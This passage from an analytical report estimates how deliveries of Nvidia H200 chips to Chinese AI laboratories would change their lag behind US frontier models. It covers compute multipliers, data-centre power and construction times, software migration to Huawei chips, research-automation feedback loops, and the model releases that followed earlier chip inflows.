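|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 (1.1–1.3) | 0.07 (0.05–0.08) | 1.5 (0.9–2.2) |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 (1.4–2.1) | 0.21 (0.15–0.25) | 4.6 (2.7–6.7) |
| 10 times | 2.8 (1.8–3.8) | 0.39 (0.28–0.46) | 8.4 (4.9–12.3) |

The months in the last column assume the frontier advances 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67). The ranges combine the extremes of both estimates, so they are fairly cautious.

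A given gain on the index represents fewer months of progress when the frontier advances faster. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier advanced about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. A gain of 0.21 units therefore equalled seven months of progress at the earlier pace, but equals less than four at the later one. The frontier has kept moving quickly since. On a rescaled version of the index, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, about 14 points above GPT-5.2 Pro nine months earlier.

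The same gain in capability can raise the score on a single benchmark by a lot or a little, depending on the starting score. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100 per cent. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, a gain of 0.21 units on a test with a slope of 5 would raise a score of 50 per cent to 74 per cent, but a score of 95 per cent only to 98 per cent.

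*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves of this kind to the best scores models reached at each level of training compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves based on older models predicted the range of newer models' scores well. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit for the same compute. A laboratory that wants a model to be better at mathematics may therefore gain as much from new training methods as from chips.

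### If algorithms work better at larger scale

If the compute-equivalent gain of a laboratory's methods grows as C^p, where C is training compute, a k-fold increase in compute multiplies effective compute by k^(1 + p). The number of months gained is then 1 + p times what it would be if the compute-equivalent gain stayed constant as compute grew.

For the change from LSTMs to Transformers, measured in LSTM compute, p was about 0.39. If G is 12, a 3.5-fold inflow would then be worth 8.4 months instead of 6. The difference between early and modern Transformers was much smaller and would add only about a week. If methods designed for small clusters got worse at larger scale, with a p of −0.2, the gain would fall to 4.8 months.

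Scale dependence could matter more because of what it implies about G. Perhaps much of the apparent progress in algorithms occurred only because the leaders kept enlarging their training runs. A restricted laboratory that already knows the same methods would then lack only the compute. In the extreme case, the months gained depend on the growth of training compute alone:

12 × ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 9 months.

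Tadepalli gives this some support, calculating from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic gains independent of scale were only about 9 per cent a year. But those experiments didn't measure improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over a recent year when training compute grew little, which the extreme case can't explain. Nine months is better treated as an upper limit.

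### If several companies share the chips

The table shows what each company would gain if 600,000 H200s went to one company or were split among four or ten, and each company started with the equivalent of 100,000 H200s.

| Companies sharing the chips | Increase in each company's compute | Months gained if G is 12 | Months gained if G is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 times | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 times | 4.4 | 3.0 |
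| 10 | 1.6 times | 2.3 | 1.5 |

A company of this size that received 10,000 H200s, as ByteDance and Tencent each did in the summer of 2026, would gain about two weeks if G is 12 and nine days if G is 40. No outside observer could distinguish a gain that small from the normal variation between models.

The same number of chips adds more capability at a laboratory that has few. According to the leaked transcript that Cunningham analyses, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is roughly 9,000 H200s. If DeepSeek had no other chips, adding 75,000 H200s would multiply its compute by nine and gain it 7 to 11 months. DeepSeek also uses Nvidia chips, so the gain would be smaller, though it could still be several months. DeepSeek's models are already among China's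 best.

Giving chips to a weaker laboratory could improve its models more than giving them to a stronger one would, without changing the country's best model. Some Chinese developers are far behind in compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

AI compute is only partly concentrated, even in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If China's leading company had 10 to 15 per cent of the national stock, it would hold 190,000 to 285,000 H200-equivalents. An allowance of 75,000 H200s would then be worth between one and two months.

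### How long the advantage would last

If both sides' algorithms improve at the same rate and only the leaders' compute grows after a delivery, the gap returns to its old size in

12 × ln k ÷ ln g months,

where g is the yearly growth of the leaders' training compute. With a k of 3.5 and a g of 5, that takes about nine months. The pace of algorithmic progress makes no difference here, since it helps both sides equally. If Chinese factories expanded the laboratory's compute by 60 per cent a year in the meantime, the advantage would last about 13 months. Any delay in getting the chips to work comes out of that time.

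American companies are still expanding very quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. IAPS's figure of 280,000 H200s for xAI's Colossus 2 data centre dates from March 2026, and by November Epoch AI put the data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The whole Hong Kong stockpile would now provide 40 per cent as much computing power as Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than six times the stockpile.

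A 100-day run on all 600,000 H200s would be one and a half times the size of the largest run that Nesov estimates for 2026. It would be a tenth of the size of the run of 2 × 10^28 operations that Nesov projects for 2028, and about 1 per cent of the size of the one projected for 2031.

Those projections also imply that growth will slow from roughly fourfold a year until 2028 to 2.2-fold a year afterwards. If the leaders' compute grew at the slower rate, a 3.5-fold inflow would keep the gap below its old size for about 19 months instead of nine. However, the same number of chips would multiply the laboratory's compute by less if its own stock had grown by then.

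## What it takes to turn delivered chips into a frontier training run

To use delivered chips, a laboratory needs absorptive capacity, meaning the power, buildings, networks, software, money and staff to put them to work. A large delivery to a prepared data centre would probably lead to a new model in 6 to 17 months. If the laboratory has to build the data centre first, the wait could approach three years.

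### From customs to a working server

Import approval was the slowest stage in 2026. Eight months passed between Trump's announcement and the first sizeable H200 deliveries, and most of the chips have still not been delivered. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* reports that every purchase needs specific approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Beijing could shorten this stage to days for the chips in Hong Kong, so the estimates here start when chips cross the border.

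A manufacturer such as Lenovo then has to build the chips into servers, along with CPUs and networking equipment. Ten thousand H200s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a big manufacturer could probably assemble in a few weeks. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would fill 75,000 servers, though some of the chips may already be installed.

### The power that 600,000 H200s need

Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the H100's power consumption as 700 watts. The H200 has the same processor, so the same figure should be about right. Suppose the rest of the server and the network use as much again, and cooling and electrical losses add a quarter. The total is

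600,000 × 0.7 kilowatts × 2 × 1.25 = 1,050 megawatts.

That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Smaller deliveries are much easier to power.

| H200s | Chips alone (megawatts) | With servers and network | With cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 14 | 17.5 |
| 75,000 | 53 | 105 | 131 |
| 600,000 | 420 | 840 | 1,050 |

Chinese regulators told companies that they could use their H200s in Hong Kong instead of bringing them to the mainland. But Hong Kong has too few suitable data centres and too little power to expand them quickly, according to The Jerusalem Post. China Money Network's *Hong Kong’s Path to Data Center Dominance Faces $2.6 Billion Financing Test* (2026) reports that the territory wants to double its live data-centre capacity to more than 1,100 megawatts by 2030. That implies it has about 550 megawatts now, which is less than the stockpile would need,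 and much of that capacity presumably serves other customers.

New capacity is coming slowly. When the government auctioned a data-centre site at Sandy Ridge, it received one bid, from the mainland company Range Intelligent. Range is trying to borrow about $2.6 billion, and some bankers doubt it could repay the loan. *For Hong Kong to succeed in AI, energy cannot be an afterthought* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) argues that the territory must draw on the neighbouring mainland region and balance AI's demand for energy against public needs. Drawing on the mainland wouldn't help with these H200s, because Beijing wants most of them kept out of there.

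Hong Kong could still run a few small clusters. Ten thousand chips would take only about 3 per cent of its present capacity.

### Idle data centres and few large clusters

The mainland has plenty of electricity, and data centres can be built where it is cheapest. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that distance from users matters little because a model takes far longer to process a request than the network takes to carry it.

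The mainland also has empty data centres. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*, a company blog post, counts more than 500 data-centre projects announced in 2023 and 2024. Builders had finished more than 150 by the end of 2024, and many stand idle. Some of these may not suit H200s, because one eight-chip server and its share of the network need about 11 kilowatts by the estimate above, as much as many ordinary data centres supply to a whole rack.

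Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how long a suitable site takes to build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the construction from satellite images and public documents. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first AI building was working by June 2025, 20 months later. Another building was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but it wasn't fully working until May 2026. The missing cooling or a shortage of chips could explain that 15-month wait.

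By August 2026 Horinger had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and used 170 megawatts, not counting cooling. About 76 per cent of the racks in the surrounding district were occupied. If Huawei's own buildings are equally full, their empty racks could hold about 38,000 H200s, provided those racks have power and cooling. Empty racks are the quickest space to use, but these would hold only a small part of the Hong Kong stockpile.

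The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's list of big data centres is Alibaba's at Zhangbei, which had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in January 2026. Installing 600,000 H200s would take between four and five sites of that size. China could install them in separate clusters, each able to handle experiments, inference or a fairly large training run, but a single run on all of them would have to exchange data over long distances. According to Introl's headline, China's new long-distance computing network is 98 per cent efficient, but that is far from enough evidence that a laboratory could train a frontier model over it.

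### Connecting and testing the chips

Training on many chips is fragile because the chips have to combine their results at every step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. When a machine fails, engineers restart the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

If each chip fails once in five years on average, and each failure loses ten minutes of training, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure every 4.4 hours and loses about 4 per cent of its time. A cluster of 50,000 chips has a failure every 53 minutes and loses about 19 per cent. For large Chinese clusters, Cunningham assumes that training makes progress only 40 to 75 per cent of the time, after accounting for failures, restarts and communication delays.

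Network layout matters too. Meituan grouped the chips for LongCat-2.0 into units of up to 48 machines joined by fast links, and reported that this raised training speed by roughly 30 per cent. It also reported finishing the run without going back to an earlier version of the model. A team that skips weeks of testing before such a run may later lose more time than it saved.

For American sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to cover interior work, racks and network connections. For Horinger's next building, it assumes three months to install the servers. Three to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate for a large delivery to a building that is ready. Adding ten thousand chips to an existing hall could take less time.

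### Moving between Nvidia's software and Huawei's

A lab that already trains on H800s can run most of its code on H200s unchanged. Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips takes much more work. Huawei introduced CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, in 2019, twelve years after CUDA appeared. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often find CANN unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to convert their training code. More than 90 per cent of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in their data were trained on Western hardware.

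Engineers also have to check that the new chips compute correctly. A model relies on many small programs, called operators, for jobs such as multiplying matrices. Engineers have to replace each one with a version for the new chip, and the new version may round numbers differently. A slight error can build up over millions of steps and ruin a run weeks after it began.

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by China Telecom and Huawei, describes the work needed to train models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The team compared results across different hardware to check the accuracy of individual operators and then of the whole training process. It also merged operators to save time, rearranged communication between chips, and wrote a system for choosing how to divide the model among them.

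DeepSeek's record with Huawei chips is less clear. Its earlier attempt to train on them failed. Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips did some of the training for V4, but Huawei hasn't specified which part. Cunningham finds no proof that they did the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Cunningham also thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. One obstacle was that the Ascend 910C can't directly process the 8-bit floating-point numbers DeepSeek trains with, so DeepSeek had to convert its models to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip. The Ascend 950 removes this problem.

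Further training of a finished model is easier to move to new chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes retraining all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Flash on a Huawei system, using material on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The team got this working with two sets of Ascend training software. The paper appeared in July, about three months after DeepSeek released the V4 preview, so adapting the code can't have taken much longer than that.

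A first full pre-training run on Ascends is harder and would probably add three to six months. That range is a judgement based on these cases, and DeepSeek's failure shows that the delay can be longer. A company has to do most of this work only once, so China Telecom and Meituan could put a new batch of Chinese chips to work much faster than a laboratory that has only ever used Nvidia's. A company that uses both Chinese and Nvidia chips has to maintain two versions of its software.

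### Customers, rivals, money and staff

New chips don't all go to training. When Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July 2026, it would have had a strong reason to use any new chips for inference. DeepSeek has more freedom. Cunningham estimates that demand for its paid services is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's roughly 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips could handle 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only V4-Pro. Depending on the mix of models, DeepSeek might therefore be able to serve all its paying customers with Ascends and use any H200s for training.

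Beijing's approvals also divide the supply among companies. Several companies with 10,000 H200s each can do useful work, but none has enough for a cluster of 50,000. Adding other manufacturers' chips doesn't solve this, because they use different software, interconnects and number formats, and there is little public evidence of a single model being trained on chips from several manufacturers. The other chips can still handle experiments and inference, which frees the H200s for the main training run.

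Money constrains the independent laboratories more than the internet giants. At $30,000 each, 75,000 H200s cost $2.25 billion before servers, buildings and power. Moonshot's latest funding round raised $3.5 billion, according to Cunningham's article, so the chips alone would use almost two-thirds of it. All 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Goldman Sachs expects China's top internet companies to invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026, according to Introl, so together they could afford the chips. But they have less income to support such spending than their American rivals. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

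Few companies employ people who have run a very large cluster. DeepSeek inherited such a team from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. By mid-2022 High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s and had spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many chips. These companies, and others that have since trained on a similar scale, would take the least time to turn a new delivery into a training run. A newcomer that received the same chips would have to hire experienced engineers or learn from its own failed runs.

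### Trial runs, the main run and post-training

The final run may use a fifth or less of a model's total compute. At that share, a laboratory that did all the work on its new cluster would need at least 120 days for experiments, smaller models and post-training, in addition to a 30-day final run. It can do many of the experiments on older chips while engineers install the new ones, so this work may add no delay. But some problems appear only on a large cluster, and finding and fixing them could take up to three months, especially for a team that has never trained at that scale.

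Cunningham estimates that the main training run for LongCat-2.0 took about 33 days on 50,000 Chinese chips. A run as large as Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days, or about 70 days on 10,000 H200s. In theory, 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could finish it in five days. But a laboratory with that hardware would probably train a bigger model instead of finishing early, so one to three months is a reasonable allowance for a training run.

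Post-training can continue after the first release. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and an improved V4-Flash at the end of July. The new V4-Flash had the same design and size as the preview version, and its gains came from 14 more weeks of post-training. DeepSeek says the new model substantially outperforms the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks.

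A laboratory could save time by using new chips to post-train a model it already has, skipping the main run. The first improvement might then arrive about five months after a large delivery, although what the model learned in pre-training would limit that improvement.

### How fast the quickest American clusters went up

xAI built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, according to the investment firm BOND. The company said that others had told it to expect 24 months. It saved time by moving into a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's records show the equivalent of 100,000 H100s there in September 2024 and 200,000 by the following February.

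Colossus 2 is a better comparison for the Hong Kong stockpile. Epoch AI lists it as having no compute at the end of February 2025, the equivalent of 280,000 H100s on 19 October, and 560,000 in early April 2026. So one of the fastest builders in the world, with good access to Nvidia's chips, took about 13 months to install almost as much compute as the Hong Kong chips could provide.

Most projects are slower. Huang said in late 2025 that an American AI supercomputer takes about three years from breaking ground and that China builds much faster (Paoli, 2025). Three years looks too high for the best American projects, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Huawei hasn't been faster than that. Its buildings at Horinger have averaged about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full capacity, according to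 Epoch AI, which estimates 550 days for a similar building at Wuhu. A Chinese company with hundreds of thousands of chips waiting to be installed would have more reason to build quickly.

Data centres still take time to build when export licences are easier to get. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates with no compute in June 2025 and expects its first 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, 18 months later.

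### The delay from delivery to a released model

The table adds up the months each stage takes for a laboratory that uses Nvidia chips and already has the software for them. The times for assembly, testing and trial runs are rough judgements, and the other times are based on the cases above.

| Stage | Large delivery to a prepared data centre | 600,000 chips in new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Server assembly and transport | 0.5–2 | Done during construction |
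| Building and power | Already in place | 13–24, including racks and network |
| Racks and network | 3–5 | Included above |
| Cluster testing | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| Extra trial runs | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Main run | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Post-training before release | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Total | 6–17 | 15.5–34 |

A company could finish sooner than the second column shows by filling one building at a time and training on the first chips while construction continues, but its first model would then use only part of the delivery. Switching to Ascend chips for the first time would push either total towards the top of its range or beyond.

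A 3.5-fold increase in compute would narrow the gap for roughly nine months, and the delay uses up much of that time. A laboratory that released its model six months after delivery would be closer to the leaders than before the chips arrived, for about three months. If it took a year, it would be slightly further behind than on the day of delivery, though much closer than without the chips.

Waiting for Beijing's import permission has caused the longest delay for the H200s approved so far. Once a batch of about 10,000 reaches the mainland, installing and connecting the chips will probably take longer than any other stage. For hundreds of thousands of chips, the main limit would be a shortage of finished data centres with enough power and cooling in one place. China has enough electricity for these data centres, but even a very fast builder would need about a year to complete them.

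## Whether more compute would also speed up research

The estimates so far assume that algorithms improve at the same pace however many chips a laboratory has. But laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, and increasingly use AI agents for some of the research. Both need chips, so more chips could help a laboratory find better methods as well as train a bigger model.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the rest can go to trial runs, synthetic data and models that companies never release.

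### The research equation

Whitfill and colleagues describe algorithmic progress with a standard equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, E is experiment compute and θ is a constant. λ measures how much additional experiments speed up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the experiments doubles the rate of progress. At lower values, the rate less than doubles because some experiments duplicate each other. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero, the same experiments bring a smaller percentage improvement as A rises.

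E therefore has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady. In the long run,

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E.

An estimate for OpenAI puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95, so A should grow almost as fast as E.

The arithmetic is easiest if λ and β are both 1, because each experiment then adds the same amount to A. Suppose a laboratory's experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing threefold a year. The table shows how much A grows in each of the next three years under four paths for E.

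| Experiment compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing threefold a year | 3.0 times | 3.0 times | 3.0 times | 3.0 times |
| Doubles at once, then grows threefold a year | 5.0 times | 3.4 times | 3.1 times | 3.0 times |
| Doubles at once, then stops growing | 3.2 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 1.0 times |
| Grows sixfold a year | 4.1 times | 5.5 times | 5.9 times | 6.0 times |

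A single doubling of E makes A grow faster for one year. After three years, A is 53 times its starting level instead of 27 times. It stays about twice as high as it would have been, but it grows at the old pace again. To keep A growing faster, the laboratory needs an extra doubling of E every year.

A country that receives only one delivery of chips is closest to the third row. Its algorithms improve slightly faster than before in the first year and then slow down sharply. After three years, A has grown only 7.6-fold. Some earlier examples assumed that a follower's algorithms keep improving threefold a year after deliveries stop. That is therefore too optimistic for a laboratory that does all its own research.

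Whitfill and colleagues also give a version in which progress depends on staff as well as experiments, with about two-thirds of the weight on staff. In that version, doubling E alone eventually raises A by 24 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when experiments are the only input.

Suppose an inflow raises a laboratory's experiment compute to 3.5 times what it would otherwise have been and keeps it there. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, the better algorithms would eventually add about two months of progress in the version with staff and about six months in the version without. This is in addition to the six months gained from a training run 3.5 times as large. About half the benefit from better algorithms would arrive within five to seven months of the chips coming into use, although the laboratory would still have to train a model with the new methods.

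### When AI agents do part of the research

AI agents can do research work, and they run on chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July.

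Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that an agent uses about 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. That is enough for agents to do the work of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level agents cost no more to run than today's models.

By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips could handle 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with its smaller V4 model. Even a tenth of that would be enough text for more than two million agents. DeepSeek doesn't have the equivalent of two million expert researchers, so the quality of its agents must limit its research more than their number does.

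Tadepalli's model shows why quality matters so much. AI can do a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. The tasks depend on one another, so the human ones eventually hold up everything else. With the paper's baseline assumptions, even unlimited agents can raise research output to at most

(1 − α)^(−2.56)

times what the staff could produce alone. If AI can do 26 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 2.2 times. At 50 per cent it is six times, and at 90 per cent it is more than 300 times. A laboratory with weak agents would quickly run out of useful work for extra chips to do. With very good agents, doubling the chips that run them would double the automated workforce at once, which would otherwise take about nine months of efficiency improvements at Tadepalli's baseline rate.

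Better agents also help build their own successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would sustain itself, with progress continuing to accelerate without more chips or people. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Raising algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually brings 1 per cent more efficiency. The loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

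Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so on this evidence the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it was getting stronger.

A weaker loop would still multiply the effect of an inflow. At 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6 of the required strength, a gain worth six months would lead to another 3.6 months, then 2.2, and so on, for a total of

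6 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 15 months.

If AI only doubled the staff's productivity, the total would be about 8.5 months. Either total would take a long time to reach, because each round requires a better model and then research done with it. Meanwhile, the leading laboratories would be advancing through the same loop with better agents.

Other estimates put the loop closer to the threshold. Tadepalli finds that the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip must both improve fast enough at the same time. Both did so in 49 per cent of simulations. Efficiency was usually the weaker factor, with each doubling of research effort bringing only about 1.07 doublings of efficiency. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

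Chan and colleagues consider what happens once AI does all the research. On their central figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But these figures come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and bigger clusters probably produced some of the progress attributed to research. Chan and colleagues expect lower returns where compute is fixed or grows slowly, as it does for a restricted state between deliveries.

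### Whether research labour can replace experiments

If more researchers could make up for missing experiments, a laboratory with good AI agents would need fewer chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, extra labour can keep speeding up research even when compute is fixed, but if it is below 1, fixed compute limits how fast research can go.

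Their main estimate was 2.6, which suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily. They then assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, and counted how many such experiments each company could afford. The estimate fell to about zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculate compute prices differently.

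Sceptics of a rapid acceleration often use estimates from manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress only about six times as fast with today's chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this limit is implausibly low, because very capable researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early, and manufacturing has no real equivalent. If σ were 0.83, the limit would be 32 times today's speed.

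Forethought also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Laboratories can therefore run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than they could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that researchers don't need to test everything near full size. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with fixed compute, because training runs kept growing and much of the measured progress came from methods that depend on scale. Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, sees this dependence on scale as one of the main points on which the dispute depends.

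Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Compute would still limit research if useful experiments had to grow with the largest training runs, or if laboratories already had more research labour than their experiments could use. In the first case, research could keep accelerating on fixed compute only if new ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

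If useful experiments must grow with the final training run, a laboratory that gets 3.5 times as much compute would have to choose between a bigger model and faster research. If it made both its experiments and its final run 3.5 times as large, it could run no more experiments than before, so research would not speed up. To run 3.5 times as many, it would have to keep its final run the same size. If small experiments are enough, it could train a bigger model and speed up research at the same time.

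### What a follower could gain

A country whose models trail by some months can copy part of its algorithmic progress, and extra experiments don't speed up the copied part. In the example above, doubling experiment compute raised A fivefold in the first year. If half the laboratory's progress came from copying, A would rise only fourfold.

Copying seems to matter a lot for China. If a laboratory did all its own research and its compute grew 60 per cent a year, while the leaders' grew fivefold, the research equation implies that it would fall more than eight months further behind every year. But Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average since 2023. Chinese compute may have grown faster than 60 per cent in some of those years, but copying and distillation probably explain much of the difference.

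The spending of MiniMax and Zhipu shows that laboratories that follow the leaders still need to run experiments. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a laboratory that immediately understood a rival's new method would need about three months to train a model with it.

A company has to divide its chips between customers and research. Suppose it has the equivalent of 100,000 H200s, with 70,000 used for customers and 30,000 for research, and then receives 75,000 more. The table shows the eventual gain from better algorithms alone, using the research equation with and without staff. It assumes that the company's research compute stays at the same higher multiple of what it would have been without the new chips.

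| Use of the new chips | Increase in research compute | Months gained from better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| All for research | 3.5 times | 2–6 |
| Same division as before | 1.75 times | 1–2.5 |
| All for customers | None | 0 |

With a delivery of 10,000 chips and the same division as before, the gain would be less than two weeks.

A company could run its research agents on Huawei chips or H20s and keep the H200s for experiments, but the agents would then compete with customers for the weaker chips.

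Revenue from serving customers can also pay for later research, but export controls and Beijing's import limits keep Chinese companies from simply ordering more H200s as they earn more. They can buy Chinese chips, if any are available, or pay the high mainland price for H200s, so each extra yuan of revenue buys less research compute than it would at an American company.

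## What models looked like after earlier inflows of chips

Chinese laboratories have obtained several batches of American chips since 2022, so we can compare the forecasts with the models that followed. None of these inflows produced a clear and lasting break in the trend, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have been a small break.

Laboratories rarely disclose when they bought their chips. The delays below therefore run from the date when a source of supply opened or closed.

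| Chips | Availability | Models that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Legal until 17 November 2023 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) | 13–14 months after legal sales ended |
| H20 | Legal in 2024 and until April 2025 | None that outsiders can trace to it | Unknown |
| Blackwell | Smuggled since about April 2025, also rented abroad | DeepSeek V4, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3 (April to July 2026) | 12–15 months after smuggled supply began |
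| H200 | Legal, in small numbers, since August 2026 | None yet | – |

### DeepSeek's H800s

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The main run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

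That widely quoted cost covers only the final training run, not staff, earlier experiments or hardware. The hardware would cost about $61 million if an H800 cost the same as an H100. The run still used far fewer chip-hours than the 30.84 million Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues rate as no better than V3.

R1 followed 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. No later Chinese record beat the previous one by as much. The gain came mainly from reinforcement learning, which taught the model to reason at length. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown with o1-preview how much this training could achieve. New chips can't explain the rise, because Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4.0 × 10^24 operations, only 18 per cent more than V3's.

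The H800s also stayed useful for a long time. Moonshot disclosed using them for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and for K2.5 in January 2026, which was 26 months after legal sales ended. A single inflow can supply several generations of models, so its effect may be too gradual to look like a jump.

### The gap from 2023 to 2026

The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how many months leading Chinese models trailed American ones at release. Each lag is given as a range because American scores rise in steps. Kimi K3's score, for example, falls between those of two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months before it.

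| Chinese model | Release | Score | Points behind the best US model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.0 | 9.2 | 7.7 or more |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | 3.5 | 14.8 or more |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 7.6 | 3.0–4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 9.6 | 3.4–6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.3–3.8 |
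| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 7.5–8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0–6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 |

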